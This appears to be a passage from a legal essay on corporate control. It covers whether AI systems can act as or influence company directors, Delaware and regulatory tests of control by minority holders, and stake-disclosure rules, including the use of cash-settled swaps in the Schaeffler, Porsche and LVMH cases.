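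### Can an AI system be a director?

Bell (2026), the chief justice of New South Wales, discussed this difficulty in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. Australian law requires a director to be an individual aged 18 or over. A company can be a shadow director because the law treats it as a person, but an AI system cannot. Bell asked why an AI system should fall outside the rule if the rule is meant to catch whoever has real influence, and how the system could be held responsible without legal personality. A claim might be brought against the company that supplied the system, the company that used it, or both, and it might matter which of them configured it. According to Stevens & Bolton, an AI system cannot be formally appointed as a director under English law either.

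Looking for a person behind the software solves part of the problem. If a supplier or a chief executive adjusts a system to favor a particular contractor, and the board always follows the system's advice, that person is arguably directing the board through the software. Section 251 could apply as it stands. It is much harder to apply when a general-purpose model recommends closing a factory and nobody intended that result, because the supplier gave the board no instruction and the model cannot be sued.

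Directors remain responsible. UK directors must exercise independent judgment. In Australia, Bell explained, directors may delegate their powers only to persons, and the rule that protects reliance on expert advice requires them to assess the advice independently. That is difficult if nobody can trace how a system reached its answer. He thought it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted an AI recommendation could use the business judgment defense, which protects directors who make informed decisions in good faith. He suggested that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI in board papers, how they checked the output and whether they consider it reliable. Under this policy, the board would know where AI had shaped its information, but shareholders and regulators would not.

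Legal scholars disagree about how far AI will replace directors. Martin Petrin, whom Bell quotes, expects it to replace them gradually until a single program does the whole board's work better than people do. Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche call this kind of reasoning the "tech nirvana fallacy", because it compares a perfect imaginary technology with real, imperfect people. Möslein concludes in *Robots in the Boardroom* that company law already bears on these systems but will have to adapt.

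Others doubt that the change would be as radical as it sounds. Oxford Law Blogs' *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* (2024) points out that companies are themselves artificial persons, and questions whether AI would decide very differently from human directors under the same constraints. One reply is that, since the 2006 Act, every British company has needed at least one director who is a natural person, so that an individual can answer for what the company does. A board of only software would remove that safeguard even if it made the same decisions.

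Formal appointments of AI systems to boards have so far been rare. Media reports cited by Möslein said that Vital had a vote, but Bell notes that it had only observer rights and was never legally a director. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund did appoint an AI system as a voting board member in 2025, according to the International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members*. Boards more often use AI to prepare for meetings. Lloyds Banking Group, for example, said in April 2026 that it had deployed a specialist AI system in its boardroom, mainly to help executives prepare. In a 2025 survey of 638 American directors that Bell cites, 35 percent said that their boards had brought AI into their oversight work. Such surveys measure how many boards use AI, not how often they follow its recommendations. An AI system with one vote on a board of nine can be outvoted, but one that prepares the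 papers for all nine directors may influence every vote without having one itself.

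## Legal tests for control without a majority

British courts look for a board that habitually follows someone's instructions. American judges and regulators more often have to decide whether a shareholder who owns 15 or 40 percent of a company controls it. In Delaware the answer matters most when the shareholder does business with the company. Suppose the 30 percent holder of the pump company sells it a factory worth 50 million for 80 million. The holder gains 30 million as the seller and loses 9 million as a shareholder, while the other shareholders lose 21 million. A controlling shareholder owes fiduciary duties to the others, and courts traditionally required the controller to show that the price and the negotiations were fair. If the holder does not control the company, a court will usually leave the deal to the judgment of the independent directors.

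### Who directs the company, or who has the votes

Judges have taken two approaches to deciding whether someone without a majority of the votes controls a company. Under the functional approach, they treat control as a question of fact and look for whoever actually directs the company's conduct, considering votes, executive posts, contracts, past dealings and ties to directors. Under the formal approach, they look for control of the board, mainly through votes, to a degree comparable with majority ownership. Laster, who favors the functional approach, dates it to at least 1912 and traces the formal approach to two Delaware decisions from 2006.

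In the 1912 case, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the Union Pacific railroad controlled a rival, the Southern Pacific, by owning 37.5 percent, and later 46 percent, of its shares. A 37.5 percent holder wins any vote in which less than 60 percent of the other shares take part, even if all of those shares vote against it. The justices also noted that Union Pacific had bought the shares to gain control, and that its president had become president of both railroads. In the 1930s the Court twice refused to rule that a shareholder with less than one third of the votes could not have control.

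Delaware judges accepted even smaller stakes as enough for control. In 1938 one found that Charles Guth controlled the candy company Loft with roughly 11 percent of its shares, because he ran it as president and hardly any director would have dared to object.

In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), the evidence of control was strong. Alcatel, a French telecommunications group, held 43.3 percent of Lynch through a subsidiary. It had named five of Lynch's eleven directors, so the other six could outvote its nominees. At one meeting, an Alcatel nominee told the other directors that they had to do what Alcatel said because it owned 43 percent. They gave way, and the trial judge found that they did so because of Alcatel's stake and not because they agreed. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the finding that Alcatel controlled Lynch.

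At KKR Financial Holdings, by contrast, the private equity firm KKR owned less than 1 percent of the shares, but its affiliate ran the company's daily business under a contract. When KKR agreed to buy the company, some shareholders sued. In 2014 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the claim that KKR was a controller because it found nothing to suggest that the directors could not freely refuse the merger. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed the next year. A functional judge would have given more weight to the management contract, though the directors' freedom to refuse would still have mattered.

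The Tesla cases moved the other way. Elon Musk owned 22.1 percent of Tesla in 2016, when it bought SolarCity, a solar company where he was also the largest shareholder. In 2018 a judge let shareholders pursue the claim that Musk controlled Tesla. The trial judge left that question undecided, finding the purchase fair even if Musk had control. In 2024 the court found that Musk, who held 21.9 percent when Tesla awarded him a pay package worth up to $55.8 billion, had controlled the company at least for that decision. It relied on his dominance as chief executive, his ties to the directors who negotiated with him and the way the negotiations went, and it canceled the package. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, in a ruling that Laster lists as upholding liability but reversing the remedy.

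### The argument for a predictable rule

Pollman and Will (2025) argue that controllers are meant to be the exception, and that Delaware courts had been finding control at smaller and smaller stakes. They trace "transaction-specific control," the idea that someone can control a single decision without controlling the company as a whole, to a few brief statements in earlier rulings. Laster counts their article and Fisch and Davidoff Solomon's *Control and Its Discontents* (2025) among the critiques that helped change the law.

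The practical complaint is that a functional test exposes companies to costly lawsuits. Suppose the pump company wants to sign a supply contract with a 20 percent holder. An independent committee and a shareholder vote could protect the deal, but they cost money and take months. Under a functional test, the company's lawyers cannot say with confidence whether these precautions are necessary. If the company skips them, any shareholder can sue, and a judge who treats control as a question of fact will often have to hold a trial to decide it. The company may then pay to settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more.

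Leo Strine decided two of the main cases. In *Cysive* (2003), he found that a founder with 35 percent of the shares, who was also chairman and chief executive, controlled the company. If three quarters of the other shares voted, a holder of 35 percent would need only about 14 percent of those votes to win. Strine conceded that judges could seldom decide before trial whether a minority shareholder had control. Ten years later, he used *Cysive* as a benchmark when he dismissed a claim against a private equity firm that held 27.7 percent of the restaurant chain Morton's and had two executives on its ten-member board.

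The more formal approach has not removed the uncertainty either. Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, owned about 28 percent of it. In litigation that began in 2017, the Court of Chancery found after a trial that he did not control Oracle, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2025. According to Young Conaway's *Delaware Corporate Updates* (2025), the Supreme Court required actual control, while the shareholder who sued had argued that the potential to influence the deal was enough.

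Laster surveys American statutes to answer the criticism that a functional test of control is new. In 1948 the SEC defined control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, in person or through others, by votes, contracts or other means. It still uses that definition, and 25 states have adopted it in their securities laws. Thirteen states presume control at 10, 20 or 25 percent, and none uses a percentage to rule control out. The statutes he surveyed on banks, insurers, investment funds and foreign buyers also use functional tests. He left out the federal tax rule, which sets a hard minimum of 80 percent, because it exists to protect revenue, not to hold powerful people accountable.

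This is good evidence that the functional approach is old and common. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the approach is unpredictable, because the consequences differ. An investor in a bank can consult the regulator first and adjust its stake, while a Delaware shareholder may learn only years after a deal that it was a controller, from a judge who can order it to pay damages. Still, the same survey includes tests that weigh many facts and are fairly predictable, so a legislature can have both qualities in one test.

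### Delaware's 2025 statute

Delaware's legislature took the formal side in March 2025. Under § 144 of the Delaware Code, a person can be a "controlling stockholder" in three ways:

- by holding a majority of the votes;
- by having the right to choose a majority of the board;
- by holding at least one third of the votes together with managerial authority over the business, if these give the person power equivalent to a majority holder's.

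Under Delaware law, a shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the directors now counts as a controller only if they hold at least one third of the votes and have managerial authority, however great their influence. Guth, with 11 percent, and Musk, with 21.9 percent, would fall short, and KKR still would not qualify. The founder of Cysive probably would. Alcatel had more than one third of the votes, but a court would have to decide whether its hold over Lynch's directors amounted to managerial authority.

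The statute also makes it easier for shareholders who do qualify as controllers to protect a deal. In most cases, they need approval from either an independent committee or a majority of the votes cast by shareholders with no stake in the matter. A controller who wants to take the company private by buying out everyone else needs both, unless it can show that the deal is fair. Yet § 203 of the same code, which limits mergers with large new shareholders, still presumes control at 20 percent. A 25 percent holder of the pump company could therefore be its presumed controller under § 203 but cannot be its controlling stockholder under § 144.

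Opponents challenged the statute almost at once. In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Rutledge v. Clearway* that the statute neither took away the Court of Chancery's constitutional powers nor unlawfully ended existing claims, as Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21* explains. In June, the Court of Chancery first applied the statute's stronger presumption that directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*, by Simmerman, Sorrels and colleagues, describes that case, *Ayers v. Foley*. The judge was Lori Will, who co-wrote the article on transaction-specific control.

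Will also decided *Dodiya v. Franklin* in August 2026. The complaint alleged that the chief executive of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, secretly sent confidential documents to the investment firm of his father, Martin Franklin. One document valued the shares at $9.73 when they traded at $3.84. Franklin's company then bought millions of shares on the stock exchange at about $3 each and reached 19.8 percent. It later took Whole Earth private at $4.875 a share.

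The father held 19.8 percent, well below the statutory minimum of one third. Because his son was a director and an officer, the Delaware Court of Chancery examined the merger under the rules for conflicted directors and officers. The court found it plausible that the board had been grossly negligent and that shareholders had voted on misleading information, so the statute did not protect the deal at that stage. Claims continue against the son and one other director, who had negotiated a $1.4 million consulting agreement. The case suggests that the new rule still leaves some remedies when a holder below one third has an ally inside the company. The shareholders would have had a harder case if the son had held no post there.

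The older case law still applies to disputes that were pending when the statute passed. Foley & Lardner's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int'l Holdco, Inc* (2026) discusses one of them. The court compared the two schools, treated the size of the stake as the strongest evidence, and found that the allegations did not show that a 26.4 percent holder had control. None of these decisions settles how much managerial authority a one-third holder needs to have control.

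### Tests that weigh stakes and ties together

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, regulates companies that control banks. These companies generally have to stay out of businesses unrelated to banking, so investors need to know in advance where control begins. Owning 25 percent of any class of a bank's voting shares counts as control outright. Below that, the Fed can still find that an investor has a "controlling influence." Rules that took effect in 2020 set out which ties to the bank create a presumption of control at each level of ownership, which the investor can try to rebut. The table shows the limits an investor must stay within to avoid the presumption.

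| Stake in the bank | Seats on the board | Business with the bank, as a share of its revenue or expenses | Senior managers from the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to under 10% | Under a quarter | Under 10% | One, but not the chief executive |
| 10% to under 15% | Under a quarter | Under 5%, on market terms | One, but not the chief executive |
| 15% to under 25% | Under a quarter, and not the chair | Under 2%, on market terms | None |

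If an investor owns 5 percent or more of a bank, a contractual right to block the hiring of senior managers, the payment of dividends or entry into a new line of business can lead the Fed to presume control. A right to receive financial reports or to be consulted from time to time does not. An investor that owns less than 5 percent has much more freedom, but the Fed presumes that a company has control, even if it owns no shares, when it directs the bank's general management or core business under a contract. KKR's contract to manage KKR Financial could have created this presumption if KKR Financial had been a bank.

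The Investment Company Act of 1940, which covers funds that pool investors' money, presumes that a holder has control above 25 percent of a company's voting shares and lacks it at or below that level. Evidence can overturn either presumption. The SEC has found control at 17 percent. In that case, the holder's officers had four of eleven board seats and two senior executive posts, and the other seven directors had joined when the holder owned 67 percent. The SEC also found control at 3 percent, where the holder was a lawyer who had been close to the company's dominant family and became president after the head of the family died. In the SEC's view, the power to influence a company from time to time is enough, even if nobody uses it.

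The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, considers whether a foreign investor could determine important matters such as closing a factory, ending a major contract or appointing senior managers. Examples in its regulations show that a smaller stake can give control when a larger one does not. An investor with 7 percent and the right to terminate the company's significant contracts has control, as does one with 9 percent and a veto over dismissing senior executives. An investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as a veto over selling the whole business.

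Accountants need a test for control because a parent company must add the revenue, assets and debts of every company it controls to its own. The international standard IFRS 10 requires power over the main activities, a stake in the results, and the ability to use that power to affect those results. In one of its examples, an investor has 48 percent of the votes. The rest belong to thousands of shareholders who each have no more than 1 percent and have no agreement to act together. The investor's votes alone are enough to give it power. Even if all the other shareholders voted, it would need less than 4 percent of their votes to win.

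In a second example in the standard, an investor holds 35 percent, three others hold 5 percent each, and the rest are scattered. Recent meetings have drawn 75 percent of all votes, including the investor's own, so the investor needs only a little over 2.5 of the other 40 percentage points to win, or about one vote in sixteen. Unlike the investor in the first example, it does not have power under the standard because it cannot carry a decision alone, even if enough other shareholders have voted its way so far. Under the reasoning in *Cysive*, which allowed for shareholders who do not vote, this investor would look like a controller if it also ran the company.

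### A 14 percent holder that is also the largest customer

Suppose a water utility owns 14 million of the pump company's 100 million shares, has two nominees on its nine-member board and accounts for 12 percent of its revenue, more than any other customer. The other owners are scattered. If three quarters of their shares are voted, the utility needs about 39 percent of those votes, in addition to its own, to win. No single company would face all the tests below, so the table applies these figures to a bank, an insurer or whatever kind of company each test covers.

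| Test | Does the holder control the company? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Presumed yes | Cutting its purchases to under 5% of revenue |
| Model law for insurers | Presumed yes | Showing the regulator that it has no control in fact |
| Investment Company Act | Presumed no | Evidence of long dominance or loyal executives |
| Foreign-investment review | Probably not | A veto over dismissing senior managers |
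| IFRS 10 | No | A contractual right to direct the main activities |
| Delaware's § 144 | No | A third of the votes and managerial authority |

The utility's purchases already trigger the Fed's presumption. Its board seats do not, since two of nine is 22 percent, but if one of the other directors left and the board shrank to eight, the utility would have exactly a quarter of the seats and would trigger the presumption that way too. A customer that accounts for 12 percent of revenue can threaten to leave, which gives it leverage beyond its votes. The Fed is concerned that a commercial company could use such leverage to influence how a bank lends its depositors' money. The utility could also escape the presumption by selling shares, but it would have to go below 5 percent, because between 5 and 10 percent its purchases would still exceed the limit.

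Most states have adopted the model law for insurers, which presumes control at 10 percent of the votes. The law excludes ordinary commercial contracts for goods as a source of control, so the utility's purchases do not count. In judging a rebuttal, the insurance regulator would therefore look at whether the utility's votes and directors decided anything, while the bank regulator would also consider those purchases.

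Congress wrote the Investment Company Act partly out of concern that fund managers would use small investors' money to gain control of companies and then exploit them. But diversified funds hold many large stakes with no such aim. The Act presumes that a holder of 25 percent or less of a company's voting stock does not control it, so these funds do not have to explain each stake. The SEC would need more evidence than two directors on the company's board and a supply contract to rebut that presumption.

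For foreign buyers, Congress wanted a moderate definition of control, because a broad one would discourage investment and a narrow one could endanger national security. Under this definition, the utility's board seats and purchases matter less than what it can decide. Its power to stop buying pumps isn't control, because that decision concerns its own business. It would have control if the supply contract also let it veto a factory closure at the supplier or choose the supplier's chief executive.

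Under IFRS 10, a supplier's dependence on its main customer does not give the customer power over it if the customer has no other rights. Consolidation would also mislead readers, because the utility would report all of the pump company's revenue and debt while having a claim on only 14 percent of its profits. Accountants have a lesser category, "significant influence," under which an investor reports only its share of the profits. The standard for this category presumes influence at a stake of 20 percent or more, but board seats and large transactions can show it at a smaller stake, so the utility would probably qualify.

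Delaware's test is the hardest to meet because a controller may be liable to other shareholders. The utility would not be a controller even if its threat to stop buying persuaded all nine directors to lower the price of pumps. A shareholder who objected could still challenge the directors, and the utility's two nominees would probably count as conflicted. Under the older case law, the shareholder could have argued that the utility controlled that one decision, but the argument would have been weak because the utility had a 14 percent stake and no executive post.

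The exclusion for commercial contracts becomes harder to apply when a supplier's product makes decisions. Suppose an insurer licenses an AI system that sets its premiums and approves its claims. The supplier owns no shares and has no board seat. The model law excludes contracts for goods and for "nonmanagement services," which would cover ordinary software. But setting premiums and approving claims is much of what an insurer's managers do, so if the supplier decides how the system behaves, a regulator could argue that the supplier provides management by contract. That argument is much weaker if the insurer's own staff configure the system and can overrule it, even if they almost never do.

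## Disclosure of large stakes and the five percent rule

People must know that the water utility owns 14 percent before they can ask whether it controls the pump company. They learn this mainly from the reports that large shareholders must file.

### Why the threshold fell from 10 percent to 5

In the 1960s, a bidder who offered its own shares for a company's shares had to register the offer and publish information about itself, but a bidder who paid cash did not. The U.S. *Williams Act* (1968) extended disclosure to cash tender offers and to large stakes built up in other ways. Anyone whose purchases took them above 10 percent of a class of a public company's shares had ten days to send a statement to the company, the stock exchange and the SEC. The Act exempted holders whose purchases over the previous twelve months came to no more than 2 percent of the class.

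In Powell's view, a 10 percent stake was a base of power from which a holder could influence company policy, and buying more than 2 percent in a year was an objective sign that the holder meant to do so.

Two years later the SEC supported a lower threshold. It gave its reasons in a memorandum included in *Investor Protection in Corporate Takeovers* (1970), the record of an October hearing held by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce. The main one was evidence that companies planning an acquisition bought up to around 9 percent on the market and then stopped to avoid disclosure. The SEC added that 10 percent of a large corporation was worth a very large amount of money. It was otherwise pleased with the law, which had produced filings on 103 tender offers and 542 large acquisitions by June 1970. Congress cut the threshold to 5 percent before the end of the year.

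Neither reason depends on how many shares it takes to control a company. The SEC saw where buyers were stopping and wanted the disclosure threshold set below that point. Buyers could respond by stopping lower, and by 1977 Lipton was listing the advantages of a 4.9 percent stake. The lower threshold still reduced the power of the largest stake a buyer could hide. If three quarters of the pump company's other shares are voted, a holder of 9.9 percent needs 42.7 percent of those votes to win, while a holder of 4.9 percent needs 46.6 percent.

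Congress could have set the threshold below 5 percent. Eisenberg, who doubted that 10 percent was enough for control, thought even a 1 percent holder had a real interest in decisions about a company's structure. But a lower threshold would cover more investors who don't seek control of the company, and each of them would have to monitor its holdings and file disclosures.

### Who counts as an owner

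The duty to disclose falls on the beneficial owner, meaning whoever has the power to vote or sell the shares, even if the register shows another name. Shares that a person has the right to acquire within 60 days, for example through an option, also count toward the five percent.

The SEC (2017) publishes its staff's answers to questions about these rules, and last updated them in November 2026. Several answers apply the definition strictly. In one, a customer tells a broker to buy up to 4.9 percent of a company, and the broker mistakenly buys more than 5 percent. The customer refuses to pay for the excess and orders the broker to sell it, but must still report because the rule does not depend on intent.

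A holder can cross the five percent threshold without trading. If the pump company buys back 4 million of its 100 million shares, someone who owns 4.9 million goes from 4.9 to 5.1 percent. That person has to report, but on a shorter form because the company caused the change.

Other answers base ownership on voting power when it is separated from the shares. An investor who hands all decisions to an adviser is still an owner if it can take them back within 60 days. Someone who sells a large stake after the record date but keeps the vote should not file a final report until the meeting is over. If several shareholders agree to vote for directors whom one of them picks, and the agreement lets that one direct the others' votes, that shareholder becomes a beneficial owner of the others' shares.

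Powell wrote in 1971 that the law traditionally treated a husband as the beneficial owner of shares held by his wife and minor children. The staff now say that marriage and a shared home are not enough to establish beneficial ownership, which depends on whether one spouse has power over the other's shares.

### What Schedule 13D reveals

The standard form is Schedule 13D. When the pump company's buyer passes 5 percent, it must give its identity and background, including the size of any penalty in certain past judgments against it. It must say where the money came from and whether it borrowed any, although it can ask the SEC to keep private the name of a bank that made an ordinary loan. It must also list the dates and prices of its recent trades and describe any contracts with others about the shares, such as options, guarantees against loss or proxy arrangements.

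The most valuable part of the form for other shareholders is the buyer's purpose. The buyer must disclose any plans to merge the company, sell its assets, replace its directors or make other major changes. Filers often write that they have no current plans but reserve the right to make some. According to the staff, a 6 percent holder that has written this must update the form once it has decided to buy the whole company and hired an investment bank to work out the terms, even if it has not yet approached the company's management.

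The form also requires information about those behind the entity that files it. A partnership must report on its general partners and on whoever controls them. In July 2026 the staff added that a fund set up to campaign at a single company must name its investors if they knew the target when they invested.

A statement of purpose is reliable only if the filer is honest, and a holder who has formed no plans has none to report. The filing also gives the holder's identity and the size of the stake, whatever the holder's plans, so it reveals voting power that the holder has not yet used. The pump company's directors would learn who was buying when the stake reached 5 percent, and they could track its growth after that because the holder must update the form whenever the stake changes by 1 percent of the company.

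### The short form and the deadlines

Most large holders are not trying to take over anything. Schedule 13G, a shorter form without the questions about funds and plans, exists for them. Three kinds of holder can use it:

- banks, insurers, fund managers and similar institutions that bought in the ordinary course of business and do not seek to influence control;
- other investors with less than 20 percent who can certify the same thing;
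- holders whose purchases fall outside the main duty, such as founders who owned their shares before the company registered them, and buyers of no more than 2 percent a year.

An investor in the last category who buys 2 million of the pump company's shares every year reaches 30 percent after fifteen years. Investors like this must file Schedule 13G after passing 5 percent, which makes the stake public, but they never have to certify that they are passive or reveal any plans.

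For more than half a century, the buyer of a 5 percent stake had ten days to report it. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) shortened this and several other deadlines, starting in 2024.

| Report | Earlier deadline | Deadline since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First Schedule 13D | 10 days after passing 5% | 5 business days after passing 5% |
| Update to Schedule 13D | "Promptly" after a material change | 2 business days after the change |
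| First Schedule 13G, institutions | 45 days after the end of the year | 45 days after the end of the quarter |
| First Schedule 13G, other passive investors | 10 days after passing 5% | 5 business days after passing 5% |

A buyer who passed 5 percent on a Monday used to have until Thursday of the following week to disclose the stake, which left eight more trading days to buy. Unless a holiday falls in between, the deadline is now the next Monday, which leaves five. An institution that passes 10 percent also has to report sooner, within five business days after the end of the month.

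The SEC argued that technology and markets had changed since it set the old deadlines. Companies that might become targets, such as FedEx and the mining group Freeport-McMoRan, supported faster updates, while investment managers and their trade associations mostly objected. The American Bar Association replied that technology was irrelevant, because the slow part of an update is collecting complicated facts and judging what to disclose. Another commenter warned that some holders might skip an update and risk a later dispute over whether the change was material, rather than make a filing that was plainly late. The SEC had proposed a deadline of one business day for updates but adopted two.

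### When a conversation costs an investor the short form

An investor that files Schedule 13G as a passive holder must certify that it does not hold the shares with the purpose or effect of "changing or influencing" control. Index fund managers own more than 5 percent of many companies and regularly meet with those companies' directors. If they could no longer use Schedule 13G, they would have to file Schedule 13D for each one and keep every filing current within two business days.

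In February 2025 the SEC's staff explained what an investor can say in such meetings without losing the short form. It may tell management its views and how they affect its votes, but it will lose the short form if it calls for the sale of the company or the election of rival directors. Pressuring management may also disqualify it. For example, a fund with 8 percent of the pump company that wants it to abolish its staggered board can say that it considers staggered boards bad for shareholders and votes with this in mind. If the fund says or implies that it will vote against the chair unless the staggered board is abolished, it may have to switch to Schedule 13D.

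The distinction is hard to apply when the fund's voting policy is public. The directors may already know that the fund votes against chairs who keep staggered boards, so they learn the same thing from the polite version as from the threat. As in the English cases on lenders and shadow directors, much depends on how the influence is used. The staff are stricter with officers and directors. One who owns more than 5 percent will probably not qualify as a passive investor, whatever they intend, because their position lets them influence management.

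Large investors reacted by holding back from meetings for a time and then adapted, with agendas sent in advance and disclaimers about the purpose of the conversation, according to Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs Aim to Clarify the Impact* (2026). Companies found it harder to learn what their biggest shareholders thought. In September 2026, SEC staff tried to reassure investors. An investor does not lose access to the short-form Schedule 13G solely for meeting a company at the company's request, explaining a past vote when the company asks, asking the company to clarify something it has published, or discussing its own views with a challenger in a proxy contest. Freedman, Mantel and Astore (2026), in *SEC Issues New Guidance Clarifying Ability of Schedule 13G Filers to Engage*, expected both companies and activist investors to welcome the change.

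It is not entirely clear how the disclosure rules apply to investors who campaign together. In October 2026 the SEC published a report on Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition involved in the 2021 Exxon election. Prentice and Kerber (2026) reported in *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group* that the regulator would bring no case. The SEC still expressed "serious concerns," according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026), and asked, among other things, when a member's votes or talks with a company could make Schedule 13G unavailable.

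These episodes show a drawback of tying the form to influence. If investors only had to report the size of their stake, they would have no reason to avoid a conversation. The SEC's rule gives other shareholders more information about activists, but it also gives everyone else a reason to make their influence less explicit.

### Lower thresholds in Europe

A holder of 3 percent of a British listed company must notify the company, and must do so again at every further whole percentage point. The EU's Transparency Directive starts at 5 percent but lets member states set a lower threshold, and Germany and the Netherlands start at 3 percent. French companies can add thresholds as low as 0.5 percent in their articles of association.

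| | United States | United Kingdom | EU minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Above 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Further reports | Every 1% on Schedule 13D | Every 1% | 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 50% and 75% |
| Time allowed | 5 business days | 2 trading days | 4 trading days |
| Must the holder state its plans? | Yes, on Schedule 13D | No | No |

If the pump company were listed in London, its buyer would have to report after 30 trading days and 30 million of purchases, instead of just over 50 days and 50 million, but the other shareholders would learn less about the buyer's intentions. Some EU countries add their own requirement that buyers state their intentions, as France does from 10 percent.

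Under section 793 of the Companies Act, a British public company that has reason to believe someone has an interest in its shares can also require that person to confirm it, however small the stake. If the person does not answer, a court can suspend the votes attached to the shares. This helps a board that already suspects someone is building a stake, for instance because a nominee account has been growing. American companies have no equivalent right to demand the name behind an account.

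### How swaps escaped the count

All these thresholds originally counted shares and rights to acquire shares. In the 2000s, investors found they could build a large position in a company without holding either.

The usual tool was a cash-settled total return swap. Suppose the pump company's buyer owns 4.9 percent and signs a swap with a bank on another 20 million shares at 10 each. If the price rises to 13, the bank pays the buyer 60 million. If it falls to 8, the buyer pays the bank 40 million. The buyer also pays a fee, roughly the interest on 200 million. No shares change hands between them, and the contract gives the buyer no votes.

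The bank normally buys 20 million shares to hedge its 200 million exposure to the pump company, so that its gains on the shares cover whatever it owes on the swap. When the swap ends, the bank no longer needs the shares and has to sell 20 percent of the company. The buyer is the obvious person to purchase the stake. The two may agree to settle the swap in shares after all, or the buyer may buy the shares on the market when the bank sells them.

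While the swap lasts, it adds little to the buyer's voting power. If the bank abstains and three quarters of the remaining shares are voted, the buyer needs 45.6 percent of those votes for a majority, down from 46.6 percent without the swap. Once the buyer owns the bank's shares, it needs only 27.9 percent. The danger is that the buyer can acquire those 20 million shares quickly and quietly, and that no rival can buy them in the meantime.

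In July 2008 Schaeffler Group, a family-owned German maker of bearings, bid for Continental, the much larger tire and car-parts company. It disclosed that it held 2.97 percent of the shares, just below the German disclosure threshold of 3 percent, and had a right to acquire another 4.95 percent, just below the 5 percent threshold for such rights. It also disclosed cash-settled swaps on about 28 percent, but maintained that it did not have to. The Bundestag (2008), Germany's parliament, described swaps on packages of under 3 percent each, which means that there were at least ten packages, each too small to trigger a notification.

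Continental learned all at once of a potential 36 percent holder. Its board had been willing to accept Schaeffler as a 20 percent investor, but Schaeffler insisted on more than 30 percent, according to European Rubber Journal's *Continental rejects takeover offer by the Schaeffler Group* (2008). Continental AG (2008) published a law professor's opinion that the swaps broke the notification rules. *Hidden Ownership in Europe* (Zetzsche, 2009) explains that the German regulator, BaFin, disagreed and concluded on 21 August that the strategy had been legal. Continental had settled the day before, with Schaeffler raising its price from €69.37 a share to €75 and promising to keep its stake to 49.99 percent until August 2012, according to a company statement on PresseBox.

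Porsche went further a few weeks later. In September 2008 it reported that it owned 35.14 percent of Volkswagen. On 26 October it announced that it had 42.6 percent in shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5 percent, a total of 74.1 percent. Since Lower Saxony owned about 20 percent, only about 6 percent was left for everyone else. Many investors had borrowed Volkswagen shares and sold them, expecting the price to fall, and now had to buy shares back when hardly any were for sale. The price quadrupled and then fell by almost half within three days, and BaFin opened an inquiry, according to *German regulator investigates Volkswagen shares manipulation*. The losses fell on people who had traded at prices that did not reflect Porsche's hidden position. Porsche's plan then failed for lack of money, and Volkswagen bought its sports-car business, although Porsche's holding company kept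 a majority of Volkswagen's votes.

In France, the luxury group LVMH used swaps to build a stake in Hermès, a rival that its founding family had controlled for generations. In October 2010 LVMH announced that it owned 14.2 percent and would soon have 17.1 percent. It had not reported passing any threshold until it exchanged its cash-settled swaps for shares. The family responded by locking just over half of the shares into a holding company. The French regulator fined LVMH €8 million in 2013 for failing to inform the public properly. The next year, LVMH agreed to give its Hermès shares to its own shareholders.

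Lawmakers closed the gap in stages. The UK began counting such contracts in 2009, Germany and France followed in 2012, and a 2013 EU directive extended the approach across the EU. Investors must now add together their shares, their rights to acquire shares and any instruments with a similar economic effect, even if these pay out only in cash. For cash-settled contracts, the rules count roughly the number of shares that a bank would need to hold as a hedge. An option on 10 million shares whose value moves 40 percent as much as the shares counts as 4 million shares. Under these rules, Schaeffler would have had to report long before it reached 36 percent.

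### Why the United States kept a narrower definition

In 2022 the SEC proposed treating holders of certain cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners of the underlying shares if they held the derivatives with the purpose or effect of influencing control. The proposal excluded swaps based on a single company's shares, for which the SEC had proposed a separate rule on reporting large positions. It would therefore have covered Porsche's options but not Schaeffler's swaps.

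The SEC dropped even this from the final version in response to comments, saying that its existing definition could already cover some holders of derivatives. It left the definition unchanged and explained how it applies. A derivative can make someone a beneficial owner if it carries power over the votes or the sale of the shares, includes a right to acquire them within 60 days, or is part of a scheme to evade the reporting rules. The SEC did clarify that anyone who files Schedule 13D must list their derivatives on the company's shares, including cash-settled ones.

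In July 2026 the SEC's staff explained how the disclosure rules apply to swaps. Signing a standard cash-settled swap does not make an investor the owner of the shares the bank holds as a hedge, and it is not by itself evidence of evasion. That changes if the investor tells the bank how to vote the shares or arranges in advance to acquire them. An investor evades the rules only if it knows, or recklessly ignores, that the swap creates a false impression that its interest is purely financial. The staff drew this standard from a 2008 letter that SEC staff wrote in a court case over hedge funds' swaps on shares of the railway company CSX. Olshan's *SEC Issues New Interpretation Q&As Relating to Formation of Investment Vehicles* (2026) told clients that the guidance should reassure investors who use swaps to build an economic interest in a company.

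The American position is defensible because a swap holder has no votes, many swaps have nothing to do with control, and disclosing positions that change daily would produce many filings of little use to other investors. Its weakness is that the staff look for an arrangement between the investor and the bank, which the investor may not need. A bank that hedges with shares will want to sell them when the swap ends, and both sides know this without discussing it.

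Whether an investor must disclose its swaps can depend on a small difference in the rest of its position. If Schaeffler's 4.95 percent had been exercisable within 60 days, American rules would have required it to add that stake to its 2.97 percent, for a total of 7.92 percent, and to file a Schedule 13D listing its swaps. The pump company's buyer, with 4.9 percent in shares and a standard swap on 20 percent, would not have to file anything.

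### Registers of who owns private companies

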